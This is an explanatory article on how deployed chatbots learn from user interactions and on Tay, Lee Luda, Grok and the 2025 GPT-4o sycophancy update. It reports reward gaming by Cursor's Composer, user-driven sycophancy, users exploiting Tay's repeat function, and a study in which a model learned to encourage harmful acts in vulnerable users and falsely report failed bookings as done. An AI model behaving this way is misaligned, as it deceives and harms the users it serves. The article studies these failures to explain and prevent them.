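# Restricting what deployed chatbots learn from users versus shielding users from their outputs

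## How does a chatbot learn from its users, and where can that be limited?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. These models compute each reply using their weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves.

A chatbot can keep learning after its release. People correct it, praise it, complain or give up, and its developer can use all of this to change it. These changes may make the chatbot more accurate and useful, or they may make it harmful. In 2016, hostile users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people, a fault that ordinary users' approval had helped cause. Measures that prevent deliberate attacks may do little to stop a chatbot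 from gradually learning to please people, and vice versa.

Developers can restrict learning by limiting which interactions may change a system, or how and when they may change it. They can also shield users by limiting which outputs reach people, or which people can use the system. Developers can do both, but each approach has drawbacks.

### Four routes for one message

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chatbot answers a few days at most and adds a warning about food poisoning. The user replies that rice is fine for two weeks and tells the chatbot to stop lecturing. A system that learns from this reply may pick up the false correction, the reasonable request about style, or both.

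A user's message first affects the current conversation, where it becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next reply. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, affect other users, or carry over to new conversations.

A chatbot can learn from its users without any change to its weights if it has a memory, meaning stored notes about a user or past tasks that the model reads later. A note might record that a user dislikes warnings or keeps rice for two weeks. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the notes can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct or delete them, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so a user has to remove both. The option "Don't mention this again" also leaves the original source in place.

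Memory usually affects one person, but it can affect others too. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing deployed language models, puts an organisation's knowledge in the same fast layer as a user's preferences, outside the base model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their weights stay frozen, and they learn only from feedback given after each task. The weakest feedback is a customer confirming that a problem is solved, and a richer kind is a correction giving the right sequence of actions. If colleagues share such a memory, one person's mistaken correction can affect all of them.

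The message may also go into a collection for later fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new examples. Unless users opt out, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. People may also read the conversations. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported on contract workers who review conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve them. Learning this way is slow because the developer must train and release another model, but it then affects everyone who uses that model.

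Training on users' chats is also hard to reverse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that if users switch off training or delete a chat, the company will not use the material in future training. The material stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. By then there is no single entry to delete, because training blends each conversation's effect with the effects of all the others across the same weights.

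The fastest way to change the weights is to train on user data soon after collecting it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. If the tests show no serious loss of ability, Cursor releases the new version, and it sometimes releases several in a day. If something goes wrong, a developer using this method can return to an earlier version, but it then also loses any improvements the model has learned since.

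| Route | When it takes effect | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | At the next reply | The user | Start a new conversation |
| Memory | In later conversations or tasks | Usually one user; a group if its members share the memory | Delete the note and the sources it came from |
| Later fine-tuning | When the developer releases the next model | Everyone who uses that model | Retrain without the data, or return to an older model |
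| Fast weight updates | Within hours | Everyone who receives the new version | Return to an earlier version and lose later improvements |

Today's large chatbots mostly use the first three. Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (October 2026) describes language models as "largely static" once deployed. One reason, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns new tasks gets worse at old ones. The paper warns that a model could also lose its safety training this way. It could then become unsafe without anyone attacking it.

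Changing the weights also creates administrative work. Before and after release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests and red-team reviews, in which testers try to make it misbehave. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that all of these refer to one specific set of weights. A company that updates its model every few hours must either repeat the tests each time or rely on results for a model it no longer runs.

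The setting that lets OpenAI train on chats is on by default for personal accounts on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business customers, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Memory has a separate switch, but when the training setting is on for a personal account, OpenAI may also train on remembered information. In 2025, Anthropic began asking its consumer users whether it may train future models on their chats, as it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

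### From a reaction to a training signal

To learn from stored conversations, a model needs some indication of which replies were good, and users supply it in two forms. Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down. When a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Implicit feedback is a reaction from which a developer infers whether the user was satisfied. The user in the rice example gave no rating, but a developer could easily infer dissatisfaction from the complaint.

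Models can use people's replies to label their own actions as good or bad. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people play a game with a model that could see ten abstract shapes. The player described three to five of them, often over several turns, and the model had to select only those. Afterwards, the original version of the model reread the games and labelled each action based on the player's next remarks. It counted "good", or moving on to the next shape, as approval and "try again" as disapproval. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the positively labelled actions and had it play again. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82% without any human annotation.

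The human player in the game knew which shapes were right, so approval was good evidence of a correct choice. In ordinary conversation, users often do not know the right answer. If the user who believes that rice keeps for two weeks objected to an accurate reply, the same labelling method would mark that reply as a failure.

Many training methods turn feedback into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. In one variant of their method, Chen and colleagues gave an approved action a score of 1, a neutral one 0 and a disapproved one −0.1. A model can learn to exploit any gap between its score and what people want. This happened twice with Cursor's model, Composer. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, and Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative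 score. Later, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

They also argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, because people who are trying to get work done notice when they don't get it. The argument holds if, in their words, "our reward truly captures what users want". In programming the reward often comes close, since users can usually tell when code fails. People reading advice about food or medicine can check much less, and a confident wrong answer may please them more than a hedged right one. In such cases, a chatbot can raise its reward through sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them.

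### Learning from the next message

Researchers in 2026 are working on continual learning, which means repeatedly updating a system from experience after its release. Before today's chatbots existed, Liu and Mazumder (2020), in *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, proposed programs that would learn facts, commands and conversational skills while talking with their users. A language model can now interpret a user's ordinary reply well enough to train on it directly.

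Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this by comparing a model with itself. After the user has responded, they show the model the earlier conversation again together with the user's response, and compute how likely it would now be to write each token of the reply that it gave. Call the conversation up to the reply $x$, the $i$-th token of the reply $y_i$, the tokens before it $y_{<i}$ and the user's next message $o$. The training signal for that token is

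$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. If the token looks better in hindsight, $A_i$ is positive and training makes it more likely; if it looks worse, training makes it less likely. In their example a user asks for only YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint lowers the probability of the superfluous words. A change of subject produces values near zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

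The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judging model compares answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its scores on the other main tests did not fall. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised the AlpacaEval score less, to 50.7, and lowered the score on hard mathematics and coding questions from 14.0 to 13.4. The method adapts to individual users much faster. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preference, so this kind of learning can be undone.

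None of those tests measures whether the model picks up harmful behaviour, but the formula shows how it could. If the model would give in to the objection about rice, the words "a few days" get a negative signal, and the update makes the model less likely to say them, even to people who never objected. If it would keep its answer, the update changes little. Kleine Buening and colleagues caution that the method cannot tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

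Another 2026 method, described by Dong, Ye and colleagues in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, uses both memory and weights. A model writes down general lessons from records of its use, and is then trained to act as if it had those lessons in front of it. In one of the two text-based puzzle games they tested, the success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.4% in the first round, compared with only 7.8% when they trained with the raw records instead of the lessons. The written lessons are also useful to anyone who wants to restrict learning, because a person can read them before they enter the weights, where they become unreadable changes to billions of numbers.

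### Two places to intervene

A developer can step in before an interaction changes the system. The simplest way is to exclude the interaction, as OpenAI does with temporary chats, which neither create memories nor feed training. Another is to wait for confirmation. Liu and Mazumder suggested holding each new lesson in a buffer until a set number of other users, chosen at random, had confirmed it. That would probably stop the claim about rice, and it would hinder data poisoning, in which people deliberately feed a system bad examples. It would not stop an error that most people share. A third option is delayed activation, in which the system learns something now but the lesson affects users only after tests. Cursor does a quick version of this with its checks before each release.

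Developers can also step in between a chatbot's outputs and its users. An output filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces a reply before anyone sees it. Developers can also close the system to some people, such as children, or open it first to a small group. A filter can catch a bad reply whatever its source, including the model's original training, which restrictions on later learning cannot change. But it leaves the model's weights as they are, so the model keeps its harmful tendency, and users see any bad replies the filter misses. A filter that blocks too much causes over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests or replies.

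The two kinds of limit also interact, because a shield can itself learn from users. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail, a component that decides whether to allow or refuse each input. Its core stays fixed, but the operator updates its memory using users' reports of wrong decisions, and this memory adjusts how the guardrail applies its rules. Because those reports may be mistaken, *LiSA* applies a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it, which limits learning within the shield. Similarly, Anthropic may train the models its safeguards team uses on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has not agreed to general training, according to its article *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

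### Who can be harmed

A chatbot can learn something from one user and harm another with it. When the false claim about rice stays in one conversation or one user's memory, the user who made it bears most of the risk. That user could correct it, but has no reason to if they believe it. Once the claim reaches the model's weights, other users get the bad advice. They never saw the conversation it came from, and they can't remove the claim by starting a new chat or clearing the chatbot's memory of them.

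Bystanders are people who do not use the chatbot but bear the consequences, such as the guests who eat the rice or a person about whom a chatbot has learned to repeat a slander. Any of the four routes can harm them, even the first, since a user can act on a single reply. Unlike users, bystanders have no settings to change and no reply to rate, and often they will not know that a chatbot was involved, so their protection depends on limits that the developer or the law sets.

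## Which chatbots learned harmful behaviour, and how?

Discussions of this problem usually focus on three public failures: Microsoft's Tay in 2016, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda in 2021 and xAI's Grok in 2025. Their causes were quite different, and it is not safe to say that any of them learned its harmful behaviour from its users. News reports nonetheless told a similar story about each, in which a company put a chatbot on a social network, the chatbot produced hate speech, and the company apologised and withdrew it.

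### Parroting, context and learning

A chatbot may come to post a slur in several ways. In parroting, a user tells the chatbot to repeat a sentence and it does so, and it need not retain anything afterwards. Context can also influence a sentence the chatbot composes itself. This context may be earlier messages, other people's posts in the same thread, or instructions from the developer. In-context learning belongs in this category, despite its name, because it ends with the conversation. Learning in the stricter sense makes a change that persists, such as a note in memory, a new entry in a collection of possible replies, or a change in the weights.

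To check whether a chatbot learned a slur from users, a tester could open a new conversation from a different account, ask a harmless question, and compare the answer with one the chatbot gave before hostile users began talking to it. If the slur appears only in the later answer, and nothing else about the system has changed, the chatbot probably learned it. Outsiders can rarely run this test because they have no record of earlier answers to the same questions, and the company has usually switched the chatbot off by the time they take an interest.

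The cause of an insulting output hardly matters to the person insulted, but it determines the fix. If the chatbot was parroting users, the developer can stop it by removing the "repeat" command. If the harmful influence came through context, the developer can end it by changing what the model reads. If the system learned the behaviour, the developer has to find what it stored and undo it.

### Tay

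Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, as Neff and Nagy recount in *Talking to Bots* (2016). Tay told jokes, played games and commented on selfies, and its developers had trained it partly on material from improvisational comedians. Motherboard reported that Microsoft's stated purpose was research on "conversational understanding". Microsoft also advertised learning from users as a feature. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, the company promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and that the experience would become more personal.

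Microsoft had taken precautions with Tay. Peter Lee, who ran its research division, wrote that the developers had "implemented a lot of filtering", studied diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) quotes this passage at length. Journalists noticed one precaution that shielded users: Tay gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Lee did not say whether any of the filtering applied to what Tay took in as well as to what it posted.

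Within hours of its release, users were goading Tay into posts about race and politics. It praised Hitler, called the Moon landings a hoax, and used expletives about Zoe Quinn, a video game designer already targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. Neff and Nagy put the total at more than 93,000 tweets, an average of nearly a hundred a minute, which was far too many for anyone to read before they appeared. Staff could only delete offensive tweets after people had seen them.

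Many of Tay's worst tweets were sentences that users had told it to post through its "repeat after me" function. Neff and Nagy describe how one user got Tay to post a white supremacist slogan this way. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan swapped screenshots and explained how to use the function. A program with no capacity to learn could have done the same thing. The tweets were still harmful because they appeared in public under Tay's name, and readers who saw a screenshot of one might never see the command.

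Not all of Tay's offensive replies repeated what users had told it to say. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described the account as first parroting users and later generating offensive material of its own. A reply that nobody dictated could have come from the public data that Microsoft collected before the release, from the wording of the question, or from what other users had told Tay earlier that day. Tay would have learned the reply from its users only in the last case.

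Rivas and colleagues treat that last explanation as settled. They write that Microsoft saved every conversation in a database and that the model retrained itself each time one was added. They add that Tay adopted phrases it had been told to repeat and that nothing filtered what it learned. For the retraining they cite Neff and Nagy, who state that they did not aim to explain Tay's inner workings or why it became antisocial. Neff and Nagy do report that Tay could store and search typical conversations and use them to rank possible answers. If users' tweets entered that store while Tay was running, Tay could have repeated one person's slur to somebody else without any change to its weights. This mechanism is plausible and would count as learning, but Microsoft has never published how Tay worked.

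The tweets themselves also do not establish whether Tay learned its harmful behaviour, because a selection of striking posts cannot separate learning from chance, provocation and human editing. Rivas and colleagues list tweets in which Tay called humans "super cool" at 8:32 on the first evening, announced that it hated everybody at 8:59 the next morning, and endorsed Hitler at 11:45. They write that the change took minutes, although by their own timestamps more than twelve hours separate the first two tweets. The apparent decline rests on a handful of more than 93,000 tweets, sent in reply to different people. One of the handful, from the second day, is a violent attack on feminists, but on the same date Tay also tweeted "i love feminism now", which International Business Times UK reproduced. Several nearly identical tweets also led some journalists to suspect that Microsoft's staff had begun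 to steer Tay's replies during the day.

Lee published Microsoft's explanation, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), on 25 March. He apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He didn't name the vulnerability, and his description fits the repeat function and a flaw in how Tay learned equally well. A company spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like the repeat function.

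Lee's post ends by arguing that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that to do AI well they need to work with many people, often in public. MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* reproduces the passage. Critics quoted by Neff and Nagy disagreed. Caroline Sinders called it a design flaw if people can teach a bot to be racist, and another writer objected to putting an easily abused bot on a service with a massive harassment problem. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky later based an ethical critique on the case. The critics have the stronger argument where Twitter is concerned. As Rivas and colleagues point out, Twitter's chief executive had admitted in 2015 that the company dealt badly with abuse, so it was especially easy to predict that Tay would meet hostile users there.

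Even so, the story that society had corrupted Tay spread quickly. Neff and Nagy analysed tweets about Tay by 1,000 users and found two broad views. Some people saw Tay as a victim whose behaviour reflected human nastiness, and others saw it as a threat and an early sign of machines getting out of control. Neff and Nagy caution that nothing in a chatbot's technical abilities justifies treating it as an objective reflection of society. Both views also depend on the assumption that Tay had absorbed what people told it, which the public evidence does not settle.

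On 30 March Microsoft put Tay back online by accident while testing it. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, telling people that they were too fast and should take a rest. The messages reached more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft withdrew Tay again. Its successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016.

### Why did Xiaoice fare better?

Microsoft had been running a similar chatbot in China since 2014, as Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recalls. Many young people confided in Xiaoice when they were lonely or had lost a job. Its size depends on whom one asks. Microsoft spoke of some 40 million people using it, and Neff and Nagy of 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. (Rivas and colleagues write of 40 million conversations, probably a confusion with the number of users.)

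Tay used the technology behind Xiaoice, which was also supposed to learn. The head of Xiaoice's development team in Beijing wrote that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". Xiaoice had many times as many conversations as Tay, so if talking with the public were enough to corrupt a chatbot like this, Xiaoice should have been corrupted too.

There are several explanations for the difference between Tay and Xiaoice. Lee said that Xiaoice had worked in a very different cultural environment, and Motherboard paraphrased him as saying that it never faced the kind of abuse Tay did. Neff and Nagy think the difference came partly from the Chinese networks being less public than Twitter, and partly from what people imagined each chatbot was for. Microsoft meant Tay to be a fun tool for young people, but many Twitter users treated it as something to test or break. Rivas and colleagues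 emphasise moderation, and suggest that Tay might have done better on a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers ask questions and moderators keep order.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations, and the two chatbots differed in too many ways for comparing them to settle the question. Xiaoice had been running for well over a year when Tay appeared, so its developers had had time to find and fix faults that never became news. Neff and Nagy call the two systems' code functionally similar, but particular functions could still have differed, and they do not report whether Xiaoice would repeat a sentence on command.

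Twitter's public audience probably mattered in two ways. It gave pranksters a reason to provoke a chatbot, which may have led to more bad replies, and it made bad replies visible. If Xiaoice said something vile in a private chat, only one person saw it, and that person may have had no wish to publish the conversation. The lack of a scandal around Xiaoice therefore doesn't show that it learned nothing harmful.

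### Lee Luda

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks, and over 80 percent of them were teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2021). It then began to make vulgar and hateful remarks about minorities, pregnant women, disabled people and LGBTQ people. After many complaints, Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021. The Next Web (2021) reported that the company said the remarks did not reflect its views and that it would bring Luda back after "fixing the weaknesses".

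Vice's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning to Talk Like a Racist Asshole* (2021) compared Luda to Tay. The mechanism was different, however, and outsiders know far more about Luda's because a regulator investigated. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Luda's developer, Scatter Lab, had used messages from the messaging app KakaoTalk, collected through two of the company's earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, though its developers had earlier given a figure of 100 billion. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them.

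Luda's replies were sentences that real women had once written to someone they knew. Training taught the model which stored message to pick. Luda therefore learned from people on a large scale, but it did so before its launch, and those people were customers of different products. The commission's findings, as the Forum reports them, include no sign that Luda's own users changed it during the weeks it was online. Restricting what Luda could learn from conversations after its release would not have helped.

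Some of Luda's hateful remarks may have come straight from the private messages, but a system that selects its replies can also produce a hateful one from harmless material. Suppose a woman once wrote "I can't stand them" to a friend about a brand of shoes. If a user asks Luda about a minority and the model picks that message as the best fit, it becomes a bigoted remark that its writer never intended. Removing hateful messages from the database would not prevent this, because the message is harmless on its own, but checking each reply together with the question might. None of the published accounts traces Luda's remarks back to the original messages, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the data and how much from the selection.

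Scatter Lab also harmed the people whose messages it had used. The commission found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt their names, telephone numbers and addresses. The company had also posted its models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names, 34 locations and people's relationships. Scatter Lab was also accused of collecting personal information from over 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

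On 28 April 2021 the commission imposed penalties totalling 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations of data protection law. According to Future of Privacy Forum, this was the commission's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. The penalties came to about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company had used. The two apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", and the commission decided that nobody could have understood from this phrase that their private messages would go into a chatbot. None of the penalties were for what Luda had said to teenagers about minorities.

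The civil courts were less lenient. About 300 people joined the initial lawsuit in January 2021, Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the plaintiffs' favour. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the identities in the data and that training the chatbot was "scientific research", which needs no consent. The court awarded each person between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, Wooyoung Lee reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025), and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under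 appeal.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X, where anyone can bring it into a discussion. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening and published an explanation a few days later.

xAI said the cause was an update to software "upstream" of the bot. The update ran for 16 hours and contained outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views. xAI added that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces much of the statement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports more specifically that an old instruction had accidentally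 ended up in Grok's system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation to tell a model how to behave. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X.

On this account, the harm came entirely from context. When a user called on Grok in a thread, the software gave the model posts from that thread along with its instructions, and the model wrote a reply to match, so extremist posts led to an extremist reply. The weights did not change, and the same model with the same instructions should have been friendly in a thread full of friendly posts. Even thousands of hostile users could not have done lasting damage this way, because Grok kept nothing from one thread to the next, but a single ordinary user who called on it in an extremist thread could still prompt a post that anyone on X might read.

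Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that private chats with Grok stayed open while its X account was frozen. Leaving them open would have been reckless if xAI had suspected the model's weights, but it makes sense if the company had traced the fault to the software connecting Grok to X. xAI's fix was also to remove the old code and restructure the system around the model, and it did not mention retraining. But only xAI could examine the system, and it had an obvious interest in blaming something other than its main product.

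Other accounts give more weight to xAI's deliberate choices. Czopek notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that the company had changed Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. She also thinks Grok's training probably played a part. xAI listed further instructions that it said had reached Grok through an "unintended action". One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please".

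These explanations can all be true. Instructions that encouraged offence would make Grok more likely to follow an extremist thread, and an instruction to match the thread would bring its extremism into Grok's posts. The model's training matters too, because it determines how far the model follows such instructions before refusing. When xAI called the fault independent of the language model, it was describing what had changed that week. But the model probably contributed to the result, since one more inclined to refuse would presumably have written fewer such posts from the same text.

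Influence through context can also turn into learning later. Czopek describes Grok as trained partly on X posts, and those posts include Grok's own and the replies of people who enjoyed them. If xAI collected that week's posts to train a later model and didn't filter them, a fault that had existed only in Grok's context could enter the new model's weights. There is no evidence that this happened, but a developer that trains on the same network where its chatbot publishes has to guard against it.

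### How often do such failures happen?

Tay, Luda and Grok became famous because they failed in public. Chatbots that learn from users without incident don't make the news. Cursor, for example, trains its coding model on users' reactions and sometimes releases several new versions in a day. Its engineers described two faults, broken commands and needless questions, neither of which resembled hate speech. To work out how often learning from users goes badly, one would need to know how many systems do it, how many updates they make and how many of those updates developers had to withdraw. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so the famous cases don't show whether the failure rate is high or very low.

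No one has published a count of how many of Tay's 93,000 tweets were offensive, how many of the offensive ones were repeated on command, or how often Tay gave a vile answer to an innocent question. Each of these figures would be better evidence about learning than another screenshot.

Case reports are also biased towards harm that is easy to recognise. People immediately notice a reply that praises Hitler, and they share it because it shocks them. They are less likely to report a chatbot that has become slightly too agreeable, because no single reply stands out and the users it affects may like it better than before.

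To prevent a repeat, it matters more how chatbots came to behave harmfully than how often they did. If xAI's account is right, limits on learning from users would not have prevented Grok's behaviour. They also would not have stopped Tay from repeating sentences on command, though they might have helped with its other replies, depending on where those came from. For Luda, the limits would have had to apply before launch, to which messages were used to build it. An output filter could in principle have caught offensive posts in all of these cases, but it would have done nothing for the people whose private messages were already in Luda.

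| Case | Route | Source of the harm | People exposed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, repeated sentences | Parroting; well attested | Users who dictated offensive sentences | Twitter's public and people named in the tweets | Microsoft deleted tweets and shut Tay down after 16 hours |
| Tay, other replies | Unknown: earlier training data, context or learning from users | Hostile users, and possibly Microsoft's own data | The same | The same; Microsoft published no technical explanation |
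| Lee Luda | Training and a database of replies, both from before the launch; a regulator established this | Private messages, and the way the model selected among them | More than 750,000 users, mostly teenagers; the groups insulted; some 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab used | Suspension, a penalty of 103.3 million won, and damages now under appeal |
| Grok | Context, with no change of weights; according to xAI | Extremist posts on X, together with xAI's instructions | X's public and the groups insulted | xAI froze the X account, removed the code and restructured the system |

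## Can a chatbot learn harm from users who mean well?

A chatbot can learn harmful behaviour from users who mean no harm. Some of Tay's users wanted it to misbehave, and a developer can at least try to keep such people's messages out of training. But users who press thumbs up because a reply pleased them are doing what the developer asked. Training on their ratings can still make a chatbot worse, because a rating reflects how a reply struck someone at the time, not whether it helped them.

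Users can approve of replies that don't benefit them. People enjoy hearing that they are right. They also usually rate a reply before acting on it, so they may approve of advice that they later realize was bad. And they often can't see what a chatbot did. Someone who asks it to book a flight sees a message confirming the booking, but not whether the airline has a record of it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

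On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

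OpenAI published two accounts of why GPT‑4o became sycophantic. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains the mechanism in more detail.

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o on several weighted reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

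Adding user ratings can change which reply a chatbot learns to favour, even if its primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$, the honest reply scores $0.8 + 0.5w$ and the flattering reply scores $0.6 + 0.9w$. The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.5, even though the primary signal still favours the honest one.

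Ratings were probably not the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model handled memory and trained it on fresher data. It thinks these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem, but it has not published an experiment that separates their effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report a simpler explanation from inside the company, which is that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

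OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. However, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so the team had only its impressions to support its objection, and the company relied on the test results instead.

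The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good ratings. The model was likely to get them whether or not it had become more useful.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But the previous version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back no further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

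OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over faults in a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a momentary rating, but it isn't the same as benefit, since a person may return daily for months to a chatbot that flatters them. Commercial pressure also remained. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

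The same newspaper investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It does not establish how much training on users' ratings contributed to any of these cases.

### An earlier warning

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on approval can lead to much worse behavior than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

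In the first experiments, every simulated user was easy to influence, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. As a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, it learned to tell customers that their bookings had gone through. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

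The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by making only 2% of the users gullible or dependent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that minority and gave almost everyone else proper advice. It could still treat the two groups differently when the researchers removed the explicit hints that a user was gullible.

If the model had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would lose it far more approval from the other 98% of users than it gained from the 2%, so training would discourage it. But a model that can tell users apart can please both groups, and training rewards it for learning to do so. No user needs to intend this, and none can see it happening to others.

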